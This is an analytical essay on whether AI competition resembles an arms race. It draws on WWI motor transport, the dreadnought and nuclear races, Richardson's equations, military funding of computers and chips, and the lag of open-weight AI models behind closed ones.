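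Trucks changed how armies could defend a front. A French division might keep 50 of them behind the lines, each able to carry 20 soldiers. Together they could move 1,000 men to a threatened part of the front at about 12 kilometers an hour without tiring them. But trucks needed roads, so horses still pulled most supplies over the last stretch to the trenches, and France was still ordering thousands of wagons in 1915. The number of animals the British army had to feed rose from 27,500 in 1914 to about 846,000 in 1918. The army, like most farmers who bought tractors, used engines and horses together.

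Trucks also needed mechanics, spare parts and drivers, and these ran short. On February 1, 1917, 44% of the trucks in one British corps were out of action. The government had made the shortage worse by ordering Halley, a Glasgow truck maker, to switch from trucks to shells in 1916.

### Tractors, tanks and aircraft

The first tanks came from farm machinery as well as from military planning. Continuous tracks spread a vehicle's weight over a larger area than wheels do, so it sinks less into soft ground. The Holt company in California was selling tracked tractors to farmers before the war. The British army tested a tracked tractor in 1908 but made little use of it. In 1915 the army began using Holt tractors to pull heavy guns.

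In October 1914, Ernest Swinton, a British officer who knew of the Holt tractor, proposed an armored tracked vehicle that could cross trenches and destroy machine guns. The navy was sponsoring similar work, and William Foster & Co., a farm machinery maker in Lincoln, got the contract. Its engineers first tried tracks from an American tractor, but these were too weak, so they designed their own. They kept the 105-horsepower Daimler engine from one of Foster's heavy tractors. The army first sent tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916.

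The tank shows how a general-purpose technology can produce a weapon that doesn't spread through trade. Civilians could buy tractors but had no use for an armed machine that crossed trenches, so each army had to decide to build one. France's first tank used lengthened tracks from the Holt tractor. Germany, where Otto, Benz and Daimler had built their engines, made only about 20 tanks during the war, because its army gave them a low priority and steel was scarce.

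Aircraft numbers grew much faster. Britain had 154 military airplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe treat this as evidence of how electricity raised war production. Electric factories surely helped, but the government also supplied money and workers, and furniture makers could build wooden airframes. Britain also depended heavily on French engines in the early years. The figures show how much a determined industrial country could expand production, but they don't isolate electricity's contribution.

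The United States shows how long this could take, even for a country that dominated car making, and why an industrial advantage is worth much less in a short war. It entered the war in April 1917 with fewer than 300 airplanes, none fit for combat. Congress soon paid for 22,500 Liberty aircraft engines, and Packard, Ford and other car companies built thousands. But when the war ended, 19 months after the country entered it, American pilots still flew mostly French and British airplanes.

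### Which armed forces benefit

Horowitz thinks how fast a technology spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganize to use it. Technologies with civilian buyers usually spread faster, because companies sell them abroad and rivals copy them. Railways spread this way in the 19th century, and no country could keep a lasting lead in them. He therefore thinks AI development led by companies could help weaker armed forces catch up.

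The evidence from trucks partly supports this. Britain bought 5,306 American trucks in the year to June 1915, and France and Russia also bought many. Russia could import trucks despite having little car industry of its own. Germany had a much better car industry, but the British blockade cut off its rubber, and by the end of the war many German trucks were running on steel tires. The ability to import could matter as much as a strong domestic industry.

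Ding and Dafoe reply that a military has adopted electricity when it uses it in communications, gunnery, transport and much else, not when it buys a dynamo. Such wide use takes many trained people. In their view, a general-purpose technology favors countries with a broad civilian industry, so it will strengthen the existing balance of power if those countries already have the strongest armed forces. For AI, they think a large supply of ordinary engineers will matter more to armed forces than a few star researchers.

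The two sides partly measure different things. Horowitz mainly describes how fast the technology becomes available, and agrees that availability is not enough. He points out that Britain invented the aircraft carrier but at first wanted the carrier's airplanes mainly to spot targets for battleships, while the Japanese and American navies learned to use carriers to strike on their own. In 1940 France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and airplanes, and Germany won quickly because it combined them better.

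Both sides have difficulty explaining the French defeat. Most German tanks had at least a radio receiver, while most French tanks had no radio, so Ding and Dafoe are right that it matters how widely an armed force uses a technology. But France had a capable electrical industry and could have made the radios. Its army had planned for slower battles, in which radios seemed less necessary. Industry can explain why Russia fell behind Britain in 1914, but among countries with enough industry, the choices of armed forces seem to matter more.

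Horowitz also considers the opposite case, in which AI would spread more like tanks than trucks because the most valuable military software has no close civilian equivalent. His example of such software is a program that coordinates a whole battle.

Even if a technology spreads widely through commerce, an armed force could still gain a large advantage from it, and the security dilemma remains. Horowitz argues that if military AI spreads slowly, states will hurry because they fear a rival's lead, and if it spreads quickly, they will hurry to keep up. Because they can't easily see a rival's progress, they are likely to assume the worst.

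### A forecast for the 2050s

In 2021, Ding and Dafoe objected to predictions that AI would transform military power within 10 or 20 years. They thought people were confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption by armed forces. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s with deep learning, in which software learns from large amounts of data. If AI follows electricity's timetable, they wrote, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They kept this forecast when the study appeared in a journal in 2023.

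The projected date for AI depends heavily on what one counts. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform American factories, and the same interval for AI, counted from the early 2010s, would end in the early 2050s. But Ding and Dafoe elsewhere date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, about 70 years after the dynamo of 1871, which would put the equivalent stage for AI in the 2080s. They also cite evidence that later general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner, which would make the date earlier.

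The forecast would be refuted if several armed forces came to rely widely on AI by the mid-2030s, but not by scattered military uses in 2026. Navies were using radio in war decades before electricity had spread through the armed forces. The historical delays came largely from training people, redesigning equipment and overcoming officers' resistance, so the forecast depends on the assumption that AI will require as much of all three. That assumption would be weaker if AI, unlike a dynamo, could do some of the training and redesign itself.

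## Two arms races: battleships and atomic bombs

Armies that adopted trucks mostly bought what companies already made for civilians, but only governments had any use for battleships. Britain and Germany each bought them partly because the other did. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* contrasts AI with two classic arms races, this naval one and the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

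### Germany's challenge at sea

By 1900 Britain imported more than half of its food, so a hostile fleet could have starved it. Its policy was to keep a navy at least as large as the next two navies combined. Germany had the strongest army in Europe but a modest navy until Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of the naval office in 1897. Navy laws in 1898 and 1900 set out a battleship-building program for years ahead. Tirpitz wanted two big ships for every three British ones. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) that Tirpitz did not plan to attack Britain. He thought a fleet of that size would make war too risky for the British, who would then have to treat Germany as an equal.

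In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. Earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and many lighter ones. *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. One naval yearbook rated it equal to two or three older ships. This was a problem for Britain too, because its lead was in the older ships. Tirpitz decided to match the new type. A 1906 German law provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years. Germany's first dreadnought, as people came to call all such ships, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's.

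The British were slow to respond. Until well after 1906, their planners worried more about France and Russia, and in December 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, proposed building fewer big ships. The German law of 1908 changed their minds. That autumn Britain's naval attaché in Berlin reported an additional German battleship. A shipbuilder had only asked for its next contract early to keep its workers in Danzig employed, but many people in Britain suspected a secret program.

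In the "navy scare" of 1909, the opposition and much of the public demanded eight new dreadnoughts, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The government agreed to start four and to add four more if they proved necessary. It ended up building all eight, which showed that Britain would pay to stay ahead. The budget that funded the ships also raised taxes on the rich, and the House of Lords rejected it, causing a constitutional crisis.

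Germany could not keep up because its parliament resisted new taxes and the country had to support a huge army. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. Britain wanted a large cut in German shipbuilding, and Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. The talks failed, but at about that time the German government began to give the army priority because Russia was rearming. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58% of the British number, well short of Tirpitz's target of two-thirds. Bönker doesn't think the naval race caused the decision to go to war, though it left each country deeply suspicious of the other.

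### The naval budgets and Wallace's test

In March 1911 the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament what each country had spent on new warships and their guns. These are some of his figures, from Hansard's *HC Deb 22 March 1911 vol 23 c561W* (1911). The figures for the last two years are estimates.

| Financial year | Britain (£ million) | Germany (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1898–99 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
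| 1904–05 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910–11 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| 1911–12 | 17.6 | 11.7 |

Over the full 13 years, British spending on new ships grew by 6.2% a year and German spending by 12.4%. But from 1904–05 to 1908–09, German spending rose by 16% a year while British spending fell by 10% a year, so only Germany was racing in those four years. In the next three years, British spending grew by 27% a year and German spending by 14.5%. This is the only part of the record that looks like Wallace's simultaneous abnormal growth, and starting from 1908–09 inflates the British rate because British spending was unusually low that year. Measured from 1904–05 to 1911–12, British spending grew by 4.4% a year, which Wallace would call normal.

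Wallace's test also concerns total military spending, which included much more than new ships. Britain spent £32.1 million on its whole navy in 1900–01, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 29 February 1904 vol 130 c1214* (1904). Hansard's *HC Deb 28 March 1912 vol 36 cc741-2W* (1912) implies about £44 million for 1911–12, so the total naval budget grew by only about 3% a year. Germany's total defense budget, including the army, rose from £63.1 million in 1909 to £68.2 million in 1912, or 2.6% a year. It then rose by 40% in 1913, mainly to pay for a larger army.

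By Wallace's measure, Germany's spending became abnormal only after it had begun to give up the naval race. Spending on new warships was less than a fifth of the German defense budget in 1911, so it could grow quickly without raising the total much. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which was low. Adjusting for it would make the growth rates slightly smaller.

This weakens one of Scharre's arguments about AI. He pointed out that AI research made up roughly 0.7% of the American defense budget in 2020. That is far less than the share Germany spent on new warships, so he was probably right about 2020. But the dreadnoughts show that an arms race can take place in one class of weapon while total military spending looks normal. A check for an arms race in AI should therefore cover spending on particular weapons as well as the whole budget.

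Many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany mattered less to British planning than the traditional account of the naval race suggests, because Britain was also building ships to defend its empire against other powers. If they are right, part of Britain's naval growth was not a reaction to Germany.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical description of an arms race. In it, x and y stand for the arms of two countries, measured, for example, by what each spends on them in a year.

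dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's spending is changing. It rises with the rival's spending, at a rate set by k or l, and falls with the burden of the country's own spending, at a rate set by a or b. Richardson called g and h grievances. When positive, they push spending up even if the rival has no weapons. They are negative if a country is content.

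Spending stops changing when x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this balance is stable if ab is greater than kl, meaning the two countries' burdens restrain them more than fear drives them. If kl is greater than ab, any movement away from the balance keeps growing.

Suppose both countries start by spending 5 billion a year and that g and h are both 2. In the stable case, k and l are 0.2 and a and b are 0.4. Each country's spending at first rises at a rate of 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 + 2 = 1 billion a year. The rise slows as the burden grows. After five years each spends about 8.2 billion a year, and spending in both countries gradually approaches 1.2/0.12 = 10 billion.

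If we swap the coefficients, so that k and l are 0.4 and a and b are 0.2, spending grows without limit. It rises at first by 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 + 2 = 3 billion a year, then faster. Each country spends about 31 billion after five years and 101 billion after ten.

A runaway race can start without a grievance. If g and h are −2 in the second case, meaning both countries are content, the balance is again at 10 billion, but it is unstable. Two countries that start at 8 billion will disarm, while two that start at 12 billion will race. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness, which is close to what Jervis later called the security dilemma.

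He tested the equations on the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. Their combined budget grew faster the larger it became, and the points fell almost exactly on the straight line his theory predicted. But there were only four points, and he had to assume both alliances had the same coefficients. Britain was not among the four countries, so the famous fit has no bearing on the dreadnoughts.

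Later tests have been disappointing. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Even a good fit would be hard to interpret, because two countries' budgets can grow together when each is giving in to its own arms manufacturers, or when both fear a third country.

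The states in the model also make no choices, as Fearon (2011) notes in *Arming and Arms Races*. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think." The German government eventually reconsidered and moved money from ships to soldiers. The equations are more useful for showing how two frightened countries could end up in a race that neither wanted than for predicting what any real pair will spend. They also assume that arms build up smoothly, which was not true of the atomic bomb.

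### The atomic bomb

When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small piece of metal, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, each split can lead to more than one other and the metal can explode. A country with half the material it needs therefore has no bomb, whereas a country with half as many dreadnoughts as its rival still has a navy. (Whether AI has any such threshold is a separate question.)

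The hard part of building an atomic bomb was getting the material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. After chemists in Germany discovered fission in 1938, scientists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The US Army took over the American effort, the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it. Companies such as DuPont built and ran the factories, but the government was the only customer, and most of the workers did not know what they were making. The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered. Its army had given up on building a bomb three years earlier, so for much of the war the Americans were racing a country that was no longer trying to build one.

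Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb by less time than American officials expected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews what scholars have learned from these years. The physicist Leó Szilárd had tried before the war to persuade colleagues not to publish their work on fission, with limited success at best. Soviet spies then infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of an American one. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, four years after the American test. Only weeks earlier, American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

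During those four years the United States proposed giving up its monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to make American dominance permanent. Growing hostility between the two countries and disputes over sovereignty also contributed to the plan's failure.

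After 1949 the competition looked more like the one over dreadnoughts. About five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union built one too. The American stockpile grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile peaked at around 40,000 in the 1980s. The first bomb had mattered enormously, but it is hard to see what either country gained by adding warheads when it already had tens of thousands.

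### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The same physics also produces electricity in reactors, which split uranium slowly and use the heat to make steam for a turbine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nuclear power had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race. They are discussing accidents with civilian AI and leave military AI aside. They reason that a country that builds unsafe reactors suffers many of the consequences itself, so its people have reason to object. Public opposition slowed or stopped nuclear power in several countries.

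Governments did not build nuclear reactors to match each other's numbers. When France built dozens of nuclear power stations in the 1970s and 1980s, West Germany had no military reason to build more. Governments competed for prestige and export orders, much as carmakers competed for customers, and several countries could succeed.

Nuclear power spread without an arms race of its own, but it was never fully separate from military nuclear technology. Britain's first large nuclear power station, which opened in 1956, also made plutonium for bombs. The most common type of power reactor grew out of the US Navy's work on submarines. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

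### What the two races had in common

Governments decided how many battleships and warheads to buy. Private firms made large profits and lobbied for more orders, but no other buyers could have kept either race going. In the market for electric motors or cars, no government could have ended the competition by canceling an order.

Each side could also count the other's weapons, or thought it could. The number of dreadnoughts became the standard measure of a navy, and later satellites could photograph missile silos. Counting helped each government decide how many weapons were enough, but it also produced false alarms. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but many Americans feared it was far ahead and responded to that fear, as the British had in 1909.

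Britain responded to the German law of 1908 with eight dreadnoughts, and Truman responded to the Soviet test with the hydrogen bomb. Such responses are the clearest difference from commercial competition. When a company copies a rival's product, its customers benefit, whereas the British and German navies largely canceled each other out. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race but could include one in military AI.

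The dreadnoughts show that a technology can spread commercially and also feed an arms race. They depended on commercially developed electrical equipment, and even the turbines that made *Dreadnought* so fast came from the electrical industry. The British engineer Charles Parsons designed his first turbine in 1884 to drive a generator. Around 1900, as Tirpitz was getting his second navy law through parliament, Parsons's company was supplying turbines to a power station in the German city of Elberfeld.

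## Computers and chips: a general-purpose technology that armed forces helped to pay for

Dreadnought builders took their turbines from a civilian industry, but computer technology mostly moved from military to civilian use. Armed forces paid for many of the first machines, and companies later sold similar ones to banks and airlines. This is the strongest historical objection to comparing AI with electricity or the engine. Those are the two examples anyone would choose to show that general-purpose technologies grow out of ordinary commerce, but the computer is more recent and much closer to AI.

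In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) studied six technologies that he considered general-purpose: interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. He argued that American military and defense-related agencies had been a major source of all six, through research funding and purchases. He had given the military little attention in an earlier book on technology and growth, although he admitted that the evidence was "sitting there in plain sight."

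### Computers for guns and air defense

During the Second World War, the US Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, usually considered the first fully electronic American digital computer. The army wanted it to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim artillery. ENIAC cost about $750,000. Its operators had to rewire it for each new problem, but its designers and the mathematician John von Neumann then worked out how a computer could store its instructions in memory.

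Von Neumann's report on the idea circulated so widely that army lawyers decided nobody could patent its basic contents. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, Mowery (2011) cites at least 19 government-funded projects that produced computers between 1945 and 1955.

The most important project of the 1950s was SAGE, an air-defense system that used computers to track approaching aircraft and help direct fighters to them. IBM built more than 50 large computers for it. The company learned to mass-produce fast memory and to let many operators use one machine at once. American Airlines' reservation system grew directly out of this work. From 1949 to 1959, the federal government paid for 59% of computer research and development at seven large companies, including IBM, General Electric and AT&T.

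Businesses soon wanted computers too. When IBM was deciding whether to produce its model 650, it expected to sell 250, including 50 to the federal government, but it sold 1,800. By 1966 the federal government had no more than a tenth of the computers installed in the United States.

### The army and the transistor

The transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier, replaced the bulky and unreliable vacuum tube. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, invented it in 1947 because the telephone network needed better switches and amplifiers. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, found no evidence that military demand did much to prompt the invention. William Shockley, who led the research, worried that the military had classified a similar discovery at another laboratory.

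The military became important in the next stage, as the historian Thomas Misa showed in a 1985 study that Ruttan and Mowery use. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps, which ran the army's communications, was paying for about half of Bell's transistor research and development. It also paid for a large transistor factory in Pennsylvania and subsidized plants at four other companies. In 1948 Signal Corps engineers had invented a way to solder a whole circuit board by dipping it. According to the U.S. Army, this led to the country's first practical mechanized production lines for electronics.

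The armed forces also helped Bell's competitors learn transistor technology. In 1951 Bell held a symposium for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists, and the military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The Justice Department was then suing AT&T under the antitrust laws, and after a settlement in 1956 AT&T licensed its transistor patents to anyone for very little. The transistor therefore had many commercial suppliers early on, partly because the military and the Justice Department wanted them.

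Military buyers also influenced what engineers worked on. The first transistors used germanium, which worked only in a narrow temperature range. The military needed a wider range, and Texas Instruments met that need with a silicon transistor in 1954. Silicon overtook germanium in 1966 and became the standard material for chips.

### Missiles, Apollo and the price of a chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and other parts on one piece of material. In the late 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own plans to make electronics smaller, and the Army spent $26 million on one of them. None of these plans produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out a practical way to manufacture it. Mowery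 compares the prospect of military orders to a prize, because it encouraged companies to risk their own money.

Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that aerospace and military systems were among the few uses in which low weight and power consumption justified the price. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use chips in its new System/360 computers.

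Two government programs created most of the early market for chips. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. NASA estimates that by 1963 the Apollo engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used about 60% of the world's available chips. Minuteman had become the largest buyer by 1965, according to the Computer History Museum.

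Slomovic's figure for the government's share of American sales includes purchases by NASA, a civilian agency whose moon program was part of the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

| Year | Government share of chip sales | Bought by the government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
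| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Chip prices fell quickly. MIT paid $1,000 for each chip in its first order, about $15 in 1963 when it ordered 3,000 at a time, and $1.58 by 1969. The Computer History Museum (2017) gives a higher figure of $20 to $30 for the 200,000 chips that Apollo used through 1965. By November 1965, a simple Fairchild chip cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965).

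Part of the fall came from practice in making chips. Mowery cites an estimate that the cost of early semiconductors dropped by 20 to 30% each time the total number ever made doubled. If the drop is 25%, eight doublings cut the cost to about a tenth (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), roughly the fall from $15 to $1.58. Government orders paid for the early doublings, when chips were too expensive for almost everyone else.

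The military also usually insisted on a second supplier for each part in case the first one failed, so companies had to share designs and manufacturing methods with a competitor. Military buyers were willing to try new firms, whereas European defense ministries mostly stayed with their established suppliers.

The $57 million that the government spent on chips in 1965 was equal to only about 0.1% of that year's American defense budget, but the chips went into one of the main weapons of the nuclear arms race. Dreadnoughts, too, took up a small part of the defense budget but mattered a great deal to an arms race.

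### When civilian buyers took over

In 1967 civilian buyers spent more on chips than the government for the first time. In another set of figures that Mowery reproduces, the government's share was 55% in 1965, so civilian buyers may have overtaken it a little earlier. Military purchases kept growing, but civilian ones grew much faster.

The government's share of sales of all semiconductors, including single transistors, peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 6% by 1973. These figures conflict with a 2006 lecture in which Ruttan put the military share in 1960 at almost 80% and said that military and related demand remained dominant well into the 1970s. The sales figures support the view that the military was decisive for a few years, but not that it dominated for decades.

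As civilian sales grew, companies designed more products for civilian customers. Intel developed its first microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip, after an order from a Japanese calculator maker. By the 1970s military chips often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration. Armed forces wanted to keep buying the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service, usually much longer than a commercial product lasted.

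In 1980 the Defense Department started a program to develop very fast chips for its own use. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but the program took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives. Intel refused to take part. The department limited commercial sales of the technology because it feared the Soviets would copy it, and the companies that joined disliked those limits. From 1987 the federal government paid half the budget of SEMATECH, a group of American chip companies trying to improve their manufacturing in response to Japanese competition. SEMATECH's supporters argued that the military now depended on the civilian industry.

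The internet also moved from military funding to mostly civilian use. Its forerunner was a network that the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began building in the late 1960s. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had proposed breaking messages into small packets so that communications could survive an attack. But ARPA's managers mainly wanted research centers to share computers, which would save the agency from buying more of them. In Britain, Donald Davies independently developed the same method with commercial uses in mind, but lacked the money to carry out his plans. Ruttan may be right that only ARPA was ready to pay for such a network, but the network's purpose was only partly military.

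### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union also used state and military money to build good computers. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a small one running by 1951. In a test in March 1961, a computer from Lebedev's institute in Moscow guided an interceptor that destroyed a missile warhead in flight. The BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, could perform about a million operations a second, and Soviet scientists used it for two decades.

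But factories made few such machines, and programs written for one type often did not run on another. At the end of the 1960s the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360. This gave Soviet users access to a lot of existing software and let several Eastern European countries share the work. The first models appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the 360's successor. Soviet engineers who copied Western chips had the same trouble, because the original manufacturer was usually selling a better chip before they had learned to make the old one.

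Computers did not spread widely through the Soviet civilian economy. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets and had little to gain from stopping production to reorganize around a computer. In the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for managing the economy, but ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full plan. Military projects got good components first, and Western export controls added to the shortages. The Agat, a personal computer modeled on the Apple II of 1977, went into mass production only in 1984.

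Soviet secrecy made matters worse. Mowery contrasts the Soviet military with the American one, which tried to share technical information about computers with companies and universities. American officers thought they would need a large civilian industry to make full use of the technology. The two countries differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much secrecy alone mattered. But the Soviet experience shows that military money was not enough to make computers spread, even in a country with excellent mathematicians and engineers.

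### Whether the military money was necessary

Ruttan tried to estimate how computers would have developed without military support. In his scenario, the first commercial electronic computer appears in 1960, about nine years late, and the minicomputer arrives in 1980 instead of around 1960. Personal computers do not spread rapidly until between 2004 and 2006. He called the dates "clearly subjective." Kenneth Flamm and Paul Edwards, two historians of computing he cites, also think development would have been slower, and Edwards puts the delay in the United States at a decade or more.

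*Review article* found Ruttan's research too casual to support his conclusions. *Crooked Timber*'s *War and Technological Progress* objects more generally that people who credit war with inventions ignore opportunity cost. Some of the engineers who worked on missile guidance might otherwise have built civilian computers, so it is hard to say whether military spending sped up technology as a whole. This objection is weaker against the narrower claim about chips, since the sales figures show that almost nobody else was buying them in 1962 and 1963.

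Ding and Dafoe accept that military money helped some general-purpose technologies early on but say that it is not necessary, citing steam and electricity. Ruttan agrees about electricity, which he says was initially developed entirely in the private sector. Steam is a slightly less clear example, because James Watt needed a machine designed for boring cannon to make accurate cylinders for his engines.

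Ruttan's examples are no more representative, because he chose technologies in which the military had played a large part. Ding and Dafoe also would not count one of them, aircraft, as general-purpose. We can't tell from either list how often general-purpose technologies depend on military money.

Even if Ding and Dafoe are right that military funding is unnecessary, a technology may still receive a great deal of it. The computer is as clearly a general-purpose technology as electricity, and its early development was closely tied to the nuclear arms race. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* describes the American military's efforts to advance electronics from 1940 to 1965 as a response to threats it considered existential. Military rivalry can therefore drive much of a general-purpose technology's development, so showing that AI is general-purpose does not rule out an arms race.

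Military funding also does not show that the technology itself is the object of an arms race. The United States bought chips for Minuteman because it wanted better missiles, and it would have wanted better missiles even if the Soviet Union had made no chips. The governments were racing to build missiles, while Texas Instruments and Fairchild were competing for customers. The share of those customers working for the government fell from nearly all in 1963 to less than half in 1967.

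## How AI is spreading through companies and their customers

AI companies, like chip makers after 1967, sell mostly to private customers. Millions of people subscribe to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Businesses buy accounts for their employees or connect their own software to a model and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. They use the models mainly to write code, answer customers, search documents and draft text.

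### Who sells AI and who pays for it

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the strongest models. These are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted only four substantial suppliers of closed models. Many more companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and the DeepSeek models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) finds that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and charge far less than foreign competitors.

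At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, almost the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Fortune's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which own the largest data centers, add up to as much as $740 billion of planned capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, though not all of that is for AI.

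Chinese developers are losing money too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with another US House committee, found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power help leading Chinese developers keep prices low. In both countries, then, customers are paying less than the full cost of what they use. This speeds up AI's spread, but it makes today's prices and number of suppliers a poor guide to future ones.

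### Measuring a lead in months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score as high on the same test. It puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In December 2024 the lag was close to ten months.

Others have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* also covers cybersecurity, measured by how well models find and exploit software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka made a general estimate in December 2026, in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" *How far behind are open models?*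 compares eight tests that have private questions with nine that have public ones.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight models' lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | General | 2 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
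| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones, probably because developers can tune models on the public questions or because the answers were in the training data. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how a model handles new work. All of these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released.

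The difference in ability between closed and open-weight models can also grow while the lag stays constant. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models began to improve by 4 points a month instead of 2, and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the difference would grow to 16 points.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open-weight models trail closed ones by about as much as China trails the United States. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told Congress that people generally considered China's best AI about seven months behind America's. The House Homeland Security Committee now warns that even a six-month lead is too much to assume in cybersecurity. It bases this on an American developer's September report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well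 as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Five months is within the range AISI had already measured in July, so this looks less like a sudden change than the committee suggests.

By any of these estimates, AI companies catch up with each other much faster than states did in the two arms races, where the second country took about three or four years to match the first. The comparison is rough because ships and bombs took longer to build.

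### How rivals learn from each other

AI developers stay close in capability partly because much of what they know is public. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, and competitors built on it. Companies now publish much less about their best models, but the basic methods are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no equally effective physical bottleneck, although advanced chips are a partial one.

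People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, much as Walter Chrysler came from Buick. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

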